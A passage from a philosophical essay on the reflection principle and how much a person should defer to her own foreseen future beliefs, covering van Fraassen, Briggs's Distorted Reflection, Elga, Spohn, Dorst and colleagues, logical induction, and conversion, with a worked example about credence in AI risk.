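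The advice to stand firm may be attractive because it is easy to imagine a slightly different case, in which the scientist expects the coming evidence to be false or misleading. She could then discount it, and Briggs would treat her case like that of LSQ or of a persuasive magician. The scientist may also have practical reasons for confidence, since it might help her career, and science might progress faster if individual researchers backed their ideas before the evidence justified it. Briggs allows for such reasons but separates them from what the scientist's evidence supports. The scientist can keep working hard on a hypothesis to which she gives a 20% credence.

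### The death or disability defence

Most critics responded to LSQ and similar cases by rejecting the reflection principle or adding an exception to it. Van Fraassen tried to defend the principle unchanged, which meant showing that the people in these cases either do not violate it or are not fully rational.

He first considers a person who is sure that she will be dead by the later time and have no opinions. She has no later credence to defer to, so she can't violate the principle. The same applies if she will be in a coma or have suffered severe brain damage.

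Van Fraassen extends the point to people who are still talking. A person may talk in her sleep, repeat what a torturer dictates with every sign of conviction, or say something a hypnotist has planted in her mind. Looking ahead, she would not say that these words will express her opinions. He treats Christensen's drug stories the same way. When the woman on LSQ announces that she can fly, she is no longer forming opinions, so she does not have a later credence of 0.99 in the sense that matters.

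This is convincing for sleep-talking but less so for LSQ, at least if the drug changes only one belief. The woman could still do her job, remember her friends' birthdays and explain fluently how her arms generate lift. She seems to have an opinion, though a mad one, and someone who denies this may be doing so only because the opinion is mad.

The defence does not help with forgetting, which van Fraassen answers separately. In his version of Talbott's example, he is sure that he had a croissant for breakfast today but will have forgotten it in a year. He thinks he should say then that he has a definite opinion about how many croissants he was eating per week but no opinion about any particular day. His present confidence would then lie within the range of opinions he foresees, because a completely vague opinion covers every probability from 0 to 1.

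He also considers what would happen if he did have exact later credences but didn't defer to them. His present credence would still have to be an average of his credences conditional on each later opinion. He could ensure this by treating the later opinions as irrelevant to what he ate, but then it's hard to see why he would form them. Or he could give them some weight and adjust all the numbers in advance so that they averaged out correctly, but that would probably defeat the point of forgetting if the point is to save effort.

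The appeal to vagueness works better for the breakfast example than for Shangri-La. A fair coin chose the traveller's route, so it would be strange for him to have no opinion about the chances when he arrives. Van Fraassen himself notes that vagueness can't rescue someone who is 100% certain of something now and thinks their opinion may later be definitely lower, and the traveller on the mountain path is in that position. Even the woman in the spaghetti example has a natural probability to use if someone asks her to bet on what she ate at the forgotten dinner. It seems better to admit that people who expect to forget things violate the principle, and that they aren't wrong to do so.

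### The integrity defence

Some people foresee a bad influence on their beliefs but will still be able to think, such as the scientist who has discovered that her diet will push her towards materialism. Van Fraassen advises her to resolve to change her mind only for good reasons. His advice is also meant to show that she doesn't violate the reflection principle.

Her case would be a counterexample only if she expected to have a later credence that she now considers unfounded, such as 90% in materialism. By making her resolution, she in effect denies that she will have such a credence, whatever sympathies the diet produces. If her considered credence reaches 90%, it will be because she has met good arguments. So, on the supposition that it will be 90%, she can be 90% confident in materialism now, as the principle requires.

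Together, the two defences form a dilemma for the critics. If a person will be able to manage her opinions at the later time, she should commit herself to managing them well and can rely on the result. If she won't, whatever she says at that time will not express an opinion of hers. Van Fraassen applies this to another of Christensen's examples, in which someone comes to believe that he is the Messiah. Integrity requires a person to promise only that he will not reach this conclusion on insufficient grounds, not that he will never reach it. If he will be unable to keep that promise, his case is no different from that of someone on a drug.

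The same commitment answers Maher's argument that people who want to satisfy the principle should want to take mind-altering drugs. Suppose a pill would make someone inexplicably sure which horse will win. If she trusts whatever she will later be sure of, the pill looks like a way of picking winners. Van Fraassen replies that if she already regards this as a bad way of forming opinions, she is committed to not using it. He compares taking the pill to raising her credence in the outcomes she wants in order to increase her expected happiness.

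Suppose onlookers tell Ulysses that the Sirens' song will make him believe the rocks are safe. Van Fraassen thinks that someone in this position can insist that he will prove them wrong, give up on managing his opinions rationally, or conclude that he will have no genuine opinion while the song lasts. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, which suggests that he does not rely on his own resolve. But in Homer he signals to his men to release him when he hears the song, which looks much like acting on an opinion.

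The dilemma does not allow for a person who expects to go wrong in a way she can describe beforehand, even though she will still have real opinions and be able to reason. Such people seem to be common. Van Fraassen himself describes a continuum from clearly pathological to clearly reasonable changes of mind, and puts fatigue, alcohol and lovers' infatuation around the middle.

### Fatigue, alcohol and infatuation

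The mistakes people make when tired often have no particular direction, and van Fraassen thinks such errors are harmless to the reflection principle. In his view, a person who expects to be overconfident or underconfident, or to form her opinion from an unreliable sample of evidence, merely foresees a wider range of opinions. He objects only to errors that will lead her away from the truth in a direction she can predict.

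This is too generous to the 1984 version of the principle. Suppose a juror has 50% credence that the defendant is guilty. She expects no new evidence, but she knows that by midnight tiredness will have moved her credence to either 30% or 70%, with equal probability whether or not the defendant is guilty. Her expected later credence is 50%, which matches her present credence and lies within the range she foresees. But on the supposition that she will be at 70%, her present credence in guilt should still be 50%, because she knows that tiredness would have caused the increase, whereas the 1984 formula requires 70%. Since van Fraassen derives that formula from his general principle for people with exact credences, he can't dismiss her case on the grounds that her errors cancel out.

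He could say that the juror should resolve to correct for her tiredness, and that if she succeeds she will stay at 50%. Green and Hitchcock's defence of reflection relies on a similar character, the mildly idealized Rational Joe, who corrects his errors whenever he notices them and expects to overrate his evidence no more than he underrates it. Briggs replies that most of us notice faults in ourselves that we suspect we can't correct. People who are not angels would be unwise to stop apologizing for past mistakes just because angels have no need to.

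Errors caused by alcohol tend toward overconfidence. Van Fraassen pictures himself speaking confidently of his ability to drive home after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine, a rum tart and a large brandy, and then asks about the same speech made in the middle of the meal. He considers Maher's example of ten drinks an unrealistic fiction, because people can't be totally sure how they will react and might become gloomy or underconfident. He also thinks people would class the effect of ten drinks with more extreme disorders. He concedes, however, that there is a slippery slope from this example to less peculiar ones, and that the disability defence does not clearly stop it.

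The diner halfway through the meal is one of these. She can follow the conversation, and her friends would hold her to any promise she made, so it's hard to deny that she has opinions. She can violate the principle without being sure what the wine will do. She only has to think that, if she ends up 95% confident that she can drive, the wine will probably have raised her confidence. Her credence now that she can drive, conditional on her ending up that confident, should then be below 95%.

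Infatuation disables people even less. The epigraph to van Fraassen's paper is a passage from Plato's *Republic* in which Socrates describes lovers who realize that their passion does them no good and force themselves to stay away. Suppose a woman has fallen in love three times, and each time wrongly believed that the man was honest. She now expects to fall in love with a fourth. She will still be able to do her job and judge the honesty of everyone else she meets, so she can't plead disability. She can resolve to judge this man on the evidence, and if she believes that the resolution will hold, she satisfies the principle. If she looks at her record and predicts that it won't, van Fraassen has to count this as a failure of rationality. Yet she has drawn the right conclusion from her evidence about herself. She is a good example of what Briggs calls self-doubt, and it is sensible for her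 to stay away, as Socrates' lovers do.

Van Fraassen recognizes that people who expect to break the principle still need advice. He compares them with people who fall short of moral ideals. For example, there ought to be no poverty, but if there is, people ought to help the poor, and anyone who won't ought at least not to exploit them. He hopes to find similar second-best rules for opinion and outlines a way to grade violations of reflection by severity, but he leaves most of the technical questions open.

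### Jeffrey's restriction

Richard Jeffrey proposed a simpler solution in 1988, in response to examples by Brian Skyrms. In one example, the villain Khan is going to infest his victim with a mindworm. As van Fraassen describes the proposal, the reflection principle applies only to the foreseen changes of mind that a person regards as reasonable. The victim of the mindworm, the woman on LSQ and the diner may all have genuine opinions later, but they don't have to defer to those opinions now, because they don't regard the coming changes of mind as reasonable.

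Van Fraassen objects that Jeffrey's version revises the principle instead of defending it, and he would rather call the extreme cases "pathological" than "not reasonable". But Jeffrey's version seems clearly better for the middle cases, because it doesn't require anyone to deny that a person in love has opinions, or to treat her realistic prediction about her own weakness as irrational.

"Reasonable" is hard to define here. The woman who has forgotten her spaghetti dinner is not unreasonable to give it a credence of 10%, so the restriction will not exempt her unless "reasonable" also implies that she keeps the information she had. Briggs's condition, that a person must be certain she will conditionalize on true evidence, is more exact and covers forgetting as well as drugs. Both approaches, however, divide foreseen changes of mind into those that meet the standard and those that don't. A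 diner who has had one glass of wine may later be slightly too confident, but her opinion could still be informative, and neither restriction by itself determines how much weight she should give it.

Jeffrey's version also lets each person decide which of her own changes of belief count as reasonable. The reader who expects a year of study to take her from 5% to 50% on AI risk could call the change unreasonable and stay at 5%. If her only reason is that she finds 50% absurd, she could dismiss any unwelcome opinion that way, and the small-town scientist could do the same to keep her hypothesis. To justify disregarding the 50%, the reader needs to identify something wrong with the year of study itself. She might have evidence, for example, that her reading list convinces people whether or not its claims are true, or that by the end she will have forgotten objections she understands now.

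## How much weight a foreseen belief deserves

After finding a fault in the year of study, the reader must still decide how far to discount the 50% she expects to reach. A reading list that persuades people too easily may persuade them slightly more often when its claims are true, in which case the belief it produces deserves some weight. Several philosophers have proposed rules that bear on how much. The first case to consider is a later belief that deserves complete trust.

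### When to trust a later belief completely

Briggs sets out the conditions for complete trust in Qualified Reflection. Supposing that a person's later credence in A will be r, her credence in A now should also be r, provided that she is certain of two things:

1. She will conditionalize on whatever she learns.
2. Her evidence will be veridical.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her own present credences, that exactly one of the bodies of evidence she can list will turn out to be all that she learns, and that she is sure conditionalizing is the right way to update. The principle then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. By the first condition, her present credence in A is already r given any one of the bodies of evidence that would bring her to r. By the second, supposing that her credence in A will be r amounts to supposing that one of those bodies of evidence is true.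 Her present credence in A on that supposition is therefore an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is also r.

Few people can be certain of both conditions, and Qualified Reflection does not apply to anyone who even slightly suspects that she will make a mistake. To move towards a more usable principle, Briggs first considers one later credence at a time. Suppose a scientist is thinking about a hypothesis that is hard to verify. A credence of 45% tomorrow may well come from good evidence and sensible reasoning, while a credence of 100% is more likely to come from a mistake. If she is certain that only conditionalizing on true evidence could bring her to 45%, she ought to defer to that credence, even if she would put little trust in a credence of 100%.

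### Subtracting the expected error

For later credences that she doesn't fully trust, Briggs gives a formula called Distorted Reflection:

P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r − D

D is the *expected departure*, the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. To find it, she supposes that she will be at r and considers each body of evidence she might then have. For each one, she subtracts from r the credence in A that she now thinks it would support. She then averages the results, giving more weight to the bodies of evidence she considers more likely. In symbols,

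D = the sum, over every W, of [r − P(A | W)] × P(W) / P(p_t(A) = r)

where each W combines one possible body of evidence with the fact that her later credence is r. D is positive if she expects to be overconfident in A and negative if she expects to be underconfident.

The tired juror of the previous section, who will drift from 50% to either 30% or 70% without any new evidence, is a simple case. D is 0.2 if she will be at 70% and −0.2 if she will be at 30%. In both cases r − D is 50%, so she should ignore the change. D can be zero even for someone who expects to make mistakes, if when she ends at 70% she is as likely to have overrated her evidence as to have underrated it by the same amount. Briggs regards this as something of a lucky coincidence, because that person then obeys the reflection principle as a result of not knowing which way she will err.

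Briggs works through a longer example, taken from Maher. Persi is a magician, and his friend is 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin has landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so eloquent that she will be certain of whatever he reports. How confident should she be now that the coin landed heads, supposing that Persi will make her certain that it did?

If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows the result, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. His report therefore supports a credence of 0.95 in heads, but her credence will be 1. D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so her present credence in heads, conditional on his convincing her, should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

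In a variation, Persi speaks slowly when he knows the answer and quickly when he is guessing, but she will believe him either way. She gives a 0.45 chance to a slow report of heads, which would justify certainty, and a 0.05 chance to a quick one, which would justify only 50%. The calculation is now

D = [(1 − 1) × 0.45 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.05] / 0.5 = 0.05

and the answer is again 0.95. A certainty of being slightly overconfident and a small chance of being badly overconfident call for the same discount.

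For LSQ, the drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly, the discount cancels the later belief entirely. If a woman's present credence that she can fly is 0.001, she may think that no evidence available by this evening would support a higher figure, and that the drug would make her confident whether or not she could fly. The discount D is then 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989, and subtracting it from the foreseen credence r gives 0.001, the credence she started with. The same happens with any other starting credence, since D is always the gap between that credence and 0.99.

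This result depends on her having no legitimate way to become 99% confident that she can fly. Briggs also considers a version in which God might come down from the clouds and announce that she can fly. That would justify a credence of 0.99, and the drug works by making her believe it has happened. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody will drug her and a one in a million chance of a real announcement. Given that she will become 99% confident, the drug is about a thousand times as likely as a real announcement to be the cause. D falls very slightly, to 0.988, and her credence that she can fly doubles to about 0.2%. If she thought the announcement as likely as the drug, her credence would be about 50%.

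Distorted Reflection adds nothing to the rules of probability, because D is defined so that r − D is a person's credence in A on the supposition that her later credence will be r. Even someone who trusted LSQ completely would satisfy the formula, with D at zero. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a hard estimate into easier ones. A bad estimate of D will still produce a bad credence. But the formula handles the cases that gave Jeffrey's restriction trouble, because a person no longer has to classify a coming change of mind as reasonable or unreasonable. For example, a diner who expects to be 95% confident that she can drive, and thinks one glass of wine will account for five points of that, can settle on 90%.

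### Lost information and lost judgement

The formula also gives the right answer for the woman who will forget her spaghetti dinner. She is certain of the dinner now but expects to give it a credence of 0.1 later, so D is −0.9 and r − D is 1. But because D is a single number, it doesn't show that her problem differs from that of the woman on LSQ. The woman who forgets her dinner will have judgement as good as ever and will only lack a fact that she has now.

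Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats missing facts and bad judgement separately. His example is a weather forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of rain but does not know that her listener has been seeding the clouds. If the listener trusts her reasoning, he should adopt the credence she would have if told about the seeding, instead of 5%. Elga calls an adviser whose reasoning we trust in this way a *guru*, and reserves the word *expert* for an adviser whose information we trust as well.

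He proposes that a person who trusts her later judgement should treat her later self as a guru:

P(A | her later credences are P′) = P′(A | X)

Here X is the information she has now but will lack later. For the woman at dinner, her later credence conditional on having seen spaghetti on her plate will be close to 100%, and she should defer to that conditional credence.

An exception for forgetting would also spare her from adopting the 10%. Elga objects that such an exception discards too much, since a later opinion ought to influence a present one even if some information will be lost in between. Suppose the reader trusts her later judgement and expects to reach 50% after her year of study, but knows that by then she will have forgotten an objection she understands today. The 50% will still draw on a year's reading, so she should start from it and estimate what she would think at the end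 of the year if somebody reminded her of the objection. Suppose she would then consider the facts behind the objection four times as likely if AI risk is false as if it is true. The reminder would bring her from 50% to 20%, so she should adopt 20% now.

People can lose track of the time as well as of facts. In another of Elga's examples, a traveller without a watch is 50% confident that his train will come, and certain that if it comes, it will arrive in exactly an hour. After fifty-five minutes he will suspect that the hour is already up, and his confidence will drop to 40%. He can predict this drop from the start, but it gives him no reason to lower his confidence now. Elga therefore adds a further condition to the formula, so that the traveller defers to what he would think after fifty-five minutes if he knew how long he had been waiting.

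These rules apply only to someone who completely trusts her later judgement, which Elga thinks is rarely appropriate. If a good forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners should conclude that she had gone mad. A person who learned that she would come to believe this herself should conclude the same about her future self. When trust is only partial, Elga recommends that a person set aside her own reasoning about the disputed question and estimate how likely the other party is to be right in circumstances like these. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic might divide a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280. The one who got $28 need not treat the answers as equally likely, because she would have said beforehand that if her friend's answer ever struck her as absurd, her friend had probably made the mistake.

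Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, approaches forgetting from the other end, from the position of the person who has already forgotten. If she finds out what she used to think, and regards her earlier state of mind as the better one, she should go back to it:

P_1(A | her earlier credences were P_0) = P_0(A)

If a man is unsure which day he is seeing the dentist but learns that yesterday he was certain it was Tuesday, he should be certain of Tuesday again. If he can't find out what he thought, his credence should be the average of the credences he may have had, weighted by how likely he thinks it is that he had each one. Spohn points out that he can't coherently guess that the appointment is on Wednesday while believing that yesterday he was quite sure it was on Tuesday.

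Spohn combines this rule with van Fraassen's into a single principle, under which a person comparing two of her states of mind follows the one she considers superior. If she expects to change for the worse, she keeps her present credence, as in the drug cases. He argues that every change is for the better or for the worse, because truth is the single standard for all opinions.

During a year of study, the reader could easily learn a great deal while her friends wear down her resistance. Spohn suggests treating such a mixed change as two changes in succession, but admits that he can't solve the case in which the loss comes before the gain. The person would have to work out what she would have believed if she had learned the new things without first losing anything. Elga's formula gives an answer if she loses only information, since she can ask what her later self would think with that information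 restored, but not if her judgement deteriorates. Spohn allows that Briggs's D may be the correct adjustment for such cases, but thinks that it takes two steps at once and that philosophers should first understand each step separately.

### A later self who has doubts

After a year studying a hard subject, a careful person may well doubt whether she has weighed the evidence properly. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a theory of deference to such *modest* experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones people ought to defer to. The theory also covers deference to a person's own credences after a change of mind.

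Suppose a woman's credence in A is 50%, and she knows that an expert's credence in A is 90% if A is true and 20% if A is false. The expert is closer to the truth than she is in either case, so she has good reason to defer to him. But if she supposes that his credence is 90%, she can infer that A is true, so her credence on that supposition is 100%, not the 90% that the reflection principle requires. The expert can't make the same inference, because he isn't certain that his is the expert opinion.

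One common repair, which Dorst and his co-authors call New Reflection, is to adopt the credence the expert would have if he learned that his opinion was the expert one. In this example he would move from 90% to 100%, which removes the conflict. But the repair also permits deference to someone who is always wrong. Suppose the "expert" gives 80% to A when it is false and 20% when it is true. If he learned that his opinion was the expert one, he too could work out the truth, so the woman satisfies New Reflection. Yet anyone who let him choose between betting on A and betting against it would lose every time.

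Dorst and colleagues propose instead that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision at all, that the expert's credences settle it rather than one's own. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Supposing that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, the person's own estimate of it must also be at least t. For a single claim, this implies

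P(A | the expert's credence in A is at least t) ≥ t

The condition has to cover quantities as well as claims. The researchers give an example of an expert who passes the corresponding test for every claim, even when the test allows for conditional credences, but who would always accept a particular bet that the person deferring to him expects to lose. They also show that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

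This standard is more lenient than the reflection principle toward a cautious later self. Suppose a juror whose credence in guilt is 50% will hear further evidence and end at either 30% or 70%. Suppose also that when she ends at 70%, the defendant is guilty nine times out of ten, and when she ends at 30%, one time in ten. Conditional on ending at 70%, her credence in guilt should now be 90%, so she violates the reflection principle and D is −0.2. She should still be happy to let her later self decide, because those decisions will be better than any she could make now. Overconfidence is more dangerous, as the reader's case shows.

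### The reader's calculation

Suppose the reader is still at 5% on AI risk but no longer certain where her year of study will take her. She thinks it may or may not convince her, where being convinced means ending the year at 50%. From what she knows of herself and the reading list, she gives a 90% chance to being convinced if the risk is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. She pictures 1,000 situations that look exactly like hers:

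| | Convinced | Not convinced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is real | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Risk is not real | 570 | 380 | 950 |
| Total | 615 | 385 | 1,000 |

Study convinces her in 615 of these situations, and the risk is real in 45 of those. If she supposes that she will be convinced, her credence in the risk should therefore be 45 in 615, or 7.3%. Her credence after she is convinced will be 50%, so D is 0.50 − 0.073 = 0.427.

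A shorter way to calculate the same figure uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the observation is that she is convinced, and the ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.5 to 19, which is a credence of 1.5 / (1.5 + 19), or 7.3%.

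If study would convince her only 10% of the time when the risk isn't real, the likelihood ratio rises to 9 and the odds become 9 to 19, a credence of 32%. The ratio would have to be 19 to justify the full 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

| Chance of being convinced if the risk is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Credence, supposing she is convinced | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
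| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% | 0.427 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 50% | 0 |

In the top row, the study has the same defect as LSQ, and its success should not change her confidence. In the bottom row, she can trust the 50% completely. If the ratio were above 19, D would be negative, and she should be more confident than the study would make her. Someone who expected to go from 5% to 90% would need a ratio of 171.

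The chance of being convinced by mistake has much more effect than the chance of being convinced correctly. A way of studying that was certain to convince the reader if the risk was real, but left her 60% chance of being convinced by mistake unchanged, would raise her credence in the risk, conditional on being convinced, only from 7.3% to 8.1%. Cutting the 60% to 10% would raise it to 32%. She would therefore gain more from learning to notice bad arguments than from making sure she meets every good one.

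None of these figures is a reason to change her credence tonight. The 7.3% is her credence on the supposition that study will convince her, and she doesn't yet know that it will. If it doesn't, her credence should fall to 5 in 385, or 1.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.615 × 7.3% + 0.385 × 1.3%, which is 5%. She should move to 7.3% if she learns only that she will be convinced, for instance from a friend who can predict her reactions perfectly but knows nothing about AI.

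At the end of the year she will know more than that, because she will have read the arguments, and some arguments that could have convinced her are better than others. As with Persi, the 7.3% could be an average over very different cases. Perhaps in one out of eight cases where she is convinced, her evidence would really support 50%, and in the other seven it would support about 1%. If she can tell these cases apart by then, she should judge the evidence she has and ignore the average. If she can't, she is like Persi's friend, who will believe him however fast he talks.

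Dorst and his co-authors propose a test that illustrates the danger of overconfidence, which is whether she would let her later self make her decisions. Suppose that at the end of the year she can buy a precaution that costs £30 and saves her £100 if AI risk is real. If she is convinced by then, at 50%, she will think it worth £50 and buy it. Suppose she now gives herself a 90% chance of being convinced if the risk is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. By her present reckoning, the precaution will then be worth only £7.30 when she is convinced, so she should not want her later self to decide. If the chances are 90% and 10%, it will be worth £32, and she should be willing to let her later self decide. But at a price of £40, her later self would still buy it, and she should object because that is more than £32. Even a likelihood ratio of 9 isn't enough for her to hand over every decision, although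 it makes her later opinion much better evidence than her present ignorance.

The answer depends on where the 90% and the 60% come from, and the formulas can't supply them. But the formulas do show that knowing the reading list has convinced most of its readers doesn't help her unless she also has some idea how many it would have convinced if its claims had been false.

### Learning by reasoning alone

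Now suppose the year of study brings no new evidence, because the reader already knows every fact she will use and spends the year working out what those facts imply. Conditionalization would leave her credence at 5%, so any change would violate the first condition of Qualified Reflection, even if it came from noticing that an argument she had dismissed was valid.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain why ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of learning. In their example, someone who knows a computer's program may still be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see or because the program calculates a distant digit of π and she hasn't done the calculation herself. Thinking can help her only in the second case. But probability theory requires her to be at least as confident of a claim as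 of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. She would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

Philosophers who discuss disagreement about arithmetic usually avoid the problem. Elga treats mathematical claims as if they were ordinary uncertain facts and assumes that reasoning changes people's credences in a way his model doesn't describe. Spohn restricts his principles to empirical matters and thinks that the formal sciences need different methods. With Elga's approach, the reader can still use the likelihood ratio. She can estimate how often a year's thought would convince her if the conclusion were true, and how often if it were false, without a theory of how that thought would change her mind.

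Garrabrant and his co-authors offer a partial theory. They describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and keeps revising them while a slow process of deduction produces theorems one by one. The algorithm has to give sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. On a day when a sentence has a probability of 0.4, traders can buy or sell for 40 cents a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices against which no trader who uses a reasonably fast method of calculation, and who risks only a limited amount of money, can make unlimited profits over time. This requirement is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. To obey the full ban, a market would have to get all of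 mathematics right immediately, while the weaker version rules out only the mistakes that an efficient trader could find and keep exploiting.

A logical inductor learns to trust its own future probabilities. One theorem states that today's probability for a sentence comes to match today's expectation of the probability it will have on some later day, which is the averaging rule for learning by thought. It is easy to see roughly why. If prices in some recognizable class of sentences regularly started at 5 cents and rose to 50, a trader could buy early, sell later and repeat the trick for ever. A second theorem, called Self-Trust, says very roughly that

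P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

where φ is a sentence. On the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor gives the sentence at least about 95% now, even if its present probability is low. This has the same shape as the condition for trusting a modest expert about a single claim.

The theorem has to allow for sentences that refer to the inductor's own probabilities. One such sentence is true if the inductor gives it a probability below 0.5 on a certain later day, and false otherwise. If the inductor gives it exactly 0.5 that day, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to that later probability. Garrabrant and his co-authors avoid the problem by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one. If the inductor supposes only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability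 of about 0.5.

Trusting one's later reasoning therefore doesn't depend on conditionalization, but this gives the reader little reassurance about her own year of thought. The theorems describe long sequences of sentences and hold only in the long run, with no useful guarantee of how soon. On any given day, a logical inductor may be badly wrong about any given sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also deals only with uncertainty about logic and mathematics, where new proofs keep exposing mistakes, and the reader won't have a regular supply of proofs to correct her beliefs about AI risk.

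A logical inductor also deserves its own trust because it meets a demanding requirement, and she has no proof that she meets it. She has to rely on her experience of long arguments that she thought through alone. If the sound ones have usually convinced her, but so have 60% of the unsound ones, a year of hard thinking that ends in conviction should raise her confidence from 5% to about 7%, as the reading list did.

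## Conversion that changes the standards of judgement

Every discount in the previous section depended on the reader's present view of what counts as good evidence. But a year of study may also change that view, and she would then work out a different discount.

The woman who expects to take LSQ distrusts the drug's effect beforehand, and she will distrust it again if the drug wears off. Someone on the verge of a religious or political conversion has no such consistent judgement to rely on. She now thinks the evidence that will change her mind is weak, and afterwards she will think she used to underrate it. She could be right either time. Whether she dismisses the coming change as corruption or welcomes it as education, she is already assuming which set of standards is better.

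### William James University

Briggs tests the reflection principle on this kind of change by imagining a university named after William James, the philosopher who defended a right to believe some things that the evidence doesn't settle. Its professors all share his view that belief is partly a matter of will. An agnostic considering a doctorate there expects that a few years among them will leave her 90% confident that God exists. The reflection principle requires her to be 90% confident now, on the supposition that she will end up at 90%. Briggs objects that enrolling at a university isn't evidence for God's existence.

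What she should think instead depends on how she regards the university. Suppose her present credence that God exists is 50%. If she thinks the university will ruin her judgement, and that it would convert her whether or not God exists, she is in the same position as the woman on LSQ. Her credence should then stay at 50% on the supposition that she will be converted.

She might instead regard the doctorate as an education. Perhaps she is bad at noticing evidence about God, and the university will teach her to notice what Briggs calls a more sentimental type of evidence. In that case she resembles the small-town scientist, who expects to learn something true and respond to it correctly. If she thinks she will become 90% confident, she should be 90% confident already.

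If she is certain that a sound education would bring her to 90%, she has learned something about the evidence that exists, and she knows it whether or not she enrols. She is therefore still not treating her enrolment as evidence, and she should remain at 90% even if the university turns her down.

Briggs also allows for a mix of education and corruption. The university might show the agnostic real evidence and teach her to overestimate its strength slightly. If that evidence would justify 80%, her expected departure is 0.10, and her credence given that she will be converted should be 80%. Or she may not know whether the university will be wholly good or wholly bad for her judgement. If she thinks the two equally likely given that she will be converted, her credence on that supposition should be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 70%.

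Briggs admits that the account can't handle every kind of education, and warns that this one "had better not cause you to justifiably question conditionalization". The difficulty begins with an education that changes only the weight the agnostic gives to a familiar experience. Suppose she now thinks that people are as likely to feel God's presence if there is no God as if there is one. If she has the feeling and conditionalizes, her credence that God exists will stay at 50%. The professors then persuade her that the feeling is nine times as likely if God exists, so when she next has it, her credence rises to 90%.

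The feeling supports only 50% by her present conditional credences, so her expected departure is 0.40. This figure is the same whether the professors are wise or foolish, because the formula measures how far she will move from her present standards, not whether the move is an improvement. Briggs's educational reading avoids this problem because the agnostic already agrees that the new evidence would be good evidence if she could perceive it.

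She can partly avoid this problem. If she now thinks the professors are good judges of religious experience, she can count the fact that they will persuade her as evidence by her present standards. But suppose they will persuade her, for good reasons, that people should not conditionalize at all. Qualified Reflection and the expected departure both take conditionalizing as the standard, so if conditionalizing might be the mistake, she can't use either to work out what to believe now.

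### Revolutions that look absurd in advance

Van Fraassen thinks that science has gone through changes at least as deep as the agnostic's. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002) he takes up the claim of Thomas Kuhn and other historians and philosophers of science that a scientific revolution changes the concepts scientists use as well as the theories they accept. He explains in his *Précis* of the book that people who have accepted the new view can understand the old one and approve of having left it, whereas people who still hold the old view find the new one absurd. They could come to accept the new view, but they can't justify doing so.

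He treats this asymmetry as a test for any theory of rational belief. We now celebrate these revolutions, so it would be a paradox if our theory implied that the scientists who took part in them were seriously irrational. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't fit what they did because, on that theory, a person should choose by the probabilities and values she has before the decision, and in a revolution those are in dispute.

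Part of van Fraassen's answer is that an opinion is rational if reason permits it, even if reason doesn't demand it. But this doesn't explain how someone who has committed herself to one way of managing her opinions can change to another without breaking that commitment. The difficulty is a particular problem for him, because his defence of the reflection principle relied on people keeping such commitments.

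He therefore adds emotion, in a broad sense taken from Jean-Paul Sartre. Jones (2009) explains in *Being moved by a way the world is not* that when a person comes to feel differently about her situation, outcomes that looked disastrous can begin to look satisfactory, and things that seemed impossible can begin to seem likely. A scientist whose feelings about a strange new theory change in this way may find it reasonable to adopt the theory.

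Jones objects that this gives the scientists no reason to trust the change while they are going through it. They can't say that their feelings show the new theory to be worth taking seriously. Jones tries to supply the missing reason with an example of his own. He is an atheist, but he is deeply moved by "A Canticle to the Waterbirds", a poem by William Everson that describes seabirds as full of God's presence. He argues that in being moved he approves of the poem as a description of the world. This shows, he thinks, that he takes himself to have some reason to treat the description seriously, even though he is convinced it is false.

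He distinguishes several stages in a conversion, such as seeing a view as a serious option, exploring it, working with it and finally believing it. He thinks his argument probably applies to the earlier stages. That restriction seems right. An atheist who is moved by a religious poem has a reason to read more religious writing with an open mind. But good poets have written movingly about gods that hardly anyone now believes in, so the experience can justify only a very small change in the atheist's credence that God exists.

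### What the convert's approval is worth

People who have been through a revolution approve of it, but that doesn't make them the best judges of it. Schwenkler explains why in *Risking Belief* (2020). He defines a conversion as an event that changes a person's commitment to the world's being a certain way, where the commitment is central to her view of the world and the new attitude is far from the old one. Someone who foresees a conversion can't say in advance whether it will improve her beliefs or damage them, but she knows that if they change, rationally or not, she will regard the change as an improvement. Schwenkler is writing about outright belief, which he distinguishes from credence, but a large change of credence raises the same problem.

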